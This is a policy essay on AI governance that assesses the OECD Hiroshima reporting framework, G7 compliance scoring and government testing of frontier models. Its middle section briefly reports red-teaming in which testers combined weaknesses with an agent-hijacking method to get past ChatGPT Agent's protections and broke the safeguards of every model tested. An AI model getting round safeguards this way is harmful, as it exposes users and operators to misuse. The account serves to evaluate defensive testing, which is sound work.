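The OECD launched a simpler version at the end of May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it (listed in OECD, 2026). They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Anthropic. Many of the others use AI without building frontier models, including the Paris transport operator RATP, the clothing retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Wider participation may help good habits spread, but we will learn little about frontier developers from a larger total.

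The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists governance and incident management as one of the form's seven parts. Organisations use this part to describe how they handle incidents, so a company could give an excellent account of its procedures every year without reporting a single incident. The form is also completed only once a year, so it could not serve as a warning system.

Nobody independently checks the answers. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD lists the organisations on its website but has said that listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

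The reports are also hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings study, lists a 10-page report from the Japanese company Abeja and a 23-page report from Amazon. It found that the flexible format let very different organisations take part but limited comparison between them, and it called for stronger verification.

The code had an effect in a narrow sense, since these reports would not exist without it, but it is much less clear whether it changed how anyone manages risk. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants reported benefits inside their organisations. This is plausible, because legal, security and research teams have to talk to one another to complete a seven-part form. But the evidence comes only from participants who had volunteered for the exercise.

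### Scoring the governments

No known scorecard tracks whether governments have kept the promises they made at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. The closest model comes from the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, which has published yearly reports since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit promises.

The group's analysts give each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. They then turn the average score, s, into a percentage:

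compliance = 50 × (s + 1)

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average compliance score of +0.61, or 80%, for the 2025 summit in Canada. The EU scored 95%, the United Kingdom 90%, the United States 73% and Japan 65%.

An 80% score is less impressive than it sounds, because a group of governments that had started on every commitment and finished none would score 50%. The scale also does not distinguish well between good results. For the 2024 summit, 16 of the 20 commitments scored 94% or more, according to the G7 Research Group. Volunteers do the scoring from public sources, so they may miss private cooperation, where much of the exchange of information about AI risks would take place.

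The choice of which commitments to score matters even more. The analysts scored 20 of the 148 commitments from Kananaskis. According to Scott in *G7 France*, AI made up just over 67% of the summit's 70 technology commitments, or about 47. The analysts scored two of these, on AI for small businesses and AI in energy supply, and gave both 88%. Neither concerns safety, but the analysts had little on that subject to choose from. Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that frontier AI governance was mostly absent from the summit.

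A government can comply with a commitment without changing its behaviour. For example, the commitment on small businesses was to "sustain investments" in programmes that help them adopt AI, so a government that carried on with an existing programme would comply fully.

The same problem would arise with the line on monitoring incidents in the Seoul Statement of Intent. Suppose an analyst scored the 11 signatories on a scale from −1 to +1, giving +1 to the EU and Australia, whose bodies have tasks of this kind, and 0 to the other nine for related work. The average would be 2/11, which converts to 59% compliance. But the EU was already preparing its reporting rules before Seoul, and the other nine would each have received 50% for doing very little.

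### When an institute's test led to a fix

The most direct evidence that government testing makes AI safer is that developers have repaired flaws it found. The American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user, and found security weaknesses that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Its testers then combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking the agent and got past the protections about half the time, according to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI CAISI UK AISI partnership strengthens AI security through joint red teaming*.

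Between May and August 2025, the British institute, UK AISI, tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails and its internal policy guidance. Anthropic gave both governments access to its models and to the system it uses to catch jailbreaks. UK AISI wrote that its work with the two companies had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to concrete improvements.

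These cases pass the test better than most because the institute found a flaw and told the developer, who then changed the product. The developers might have found some of the flaws themselves, since they also employ testers and pay outsiders to report problems. But the American centre discovered an attack that its own experts had initially dismissed, which suggests that the additional testing was worthwhile.

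It is harder to tell how much safer the models became. By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, and its testers needed 40 times longer to break through safeguards than two years before, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). They still broke through the safeguards of every model. The improvement also includes the developers' own work, and the institute has not published an estimate of how much it contributed itself.

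There is no clear public case of an institute's test stopping or delaying a release. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (News Times, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the British institute became the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. Security experts cited the findings widely, but Anthropic had already decided not to make the model public.

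That June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, the Future of Life Institute reports. The department cited national security and used its powers over exports, which did not depend on a declaration or the companies' voluntary testing agreements.

The link between the declarations and the fixes is fairly weak, because the institutes that did the testing were already being set up before governments signed anything. The Bletchley summit may still have helped. Several governments and leading companies backed testing before release in a separate statement at the summit, which would have made it more awkward for a company to refuse testing.

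### Are the declarations just talk?

A sceptic would say that companies and national laws change behaviour and the declarations do not. The reporting laws support this view, because they have domestic origins and OpenAI and Anthropic sent reports to Brussels while EU rules were in force. The suspension of Fable 5 also supports it. The summits' promises on incidents made no visible difference in 2026, when outsiders or the companies disclosed most of the cases.

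The Seoul frameworks are harder to dismiss as mere talk. Most of the signatories did what they had promised, and seven companies published within about three months of one another, around a date set at a summit, when no law yet required it. The International Network is also hard to dismiss, though neither result proves that anyone is safer.

Defenders of the declarations claim only that they create shared methods and expectations, which later rules draw on. Safety frameworks fit this account well. A few companies invented them, governments at Seoul made them a common expectation, and the EU's code and California's law then made them part of regulation. California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached.

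The Seoul commitments may have influenced companies that never signed them. An older copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* points to a Carnegie article on how a set of Chinese safety commitments mirrors those made at Seoul. But none of the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had published a safety framework by late 2025. Few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

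California's legislators could have copied Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework even without the Seoul summit. The summit probably helped by getting more companies to adopt frameworks, because it is easier to require something of a whole industry when twelve companies already do it than when three do.

The evidence on shared testing methods is mixed. The Network's members now have common guidance, and the British and American institutes jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026, as UK AISI reported. But OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the two institutes' tests are not standardised, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. No reporting law yet relies on a test that the Network designed.

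On incidents, influence has mostly run the other way, since the OECD's definition borrowed from the EU's law and the American states copied one another. Safety frameworks may have differed because governments had examples to copy in 2024. Three companies had already written frameworks, so a government could point to one and ask other companies for the same, but no frontier developer had a tested procedure for telling a foreign hospital that an AI agent had been in its network.
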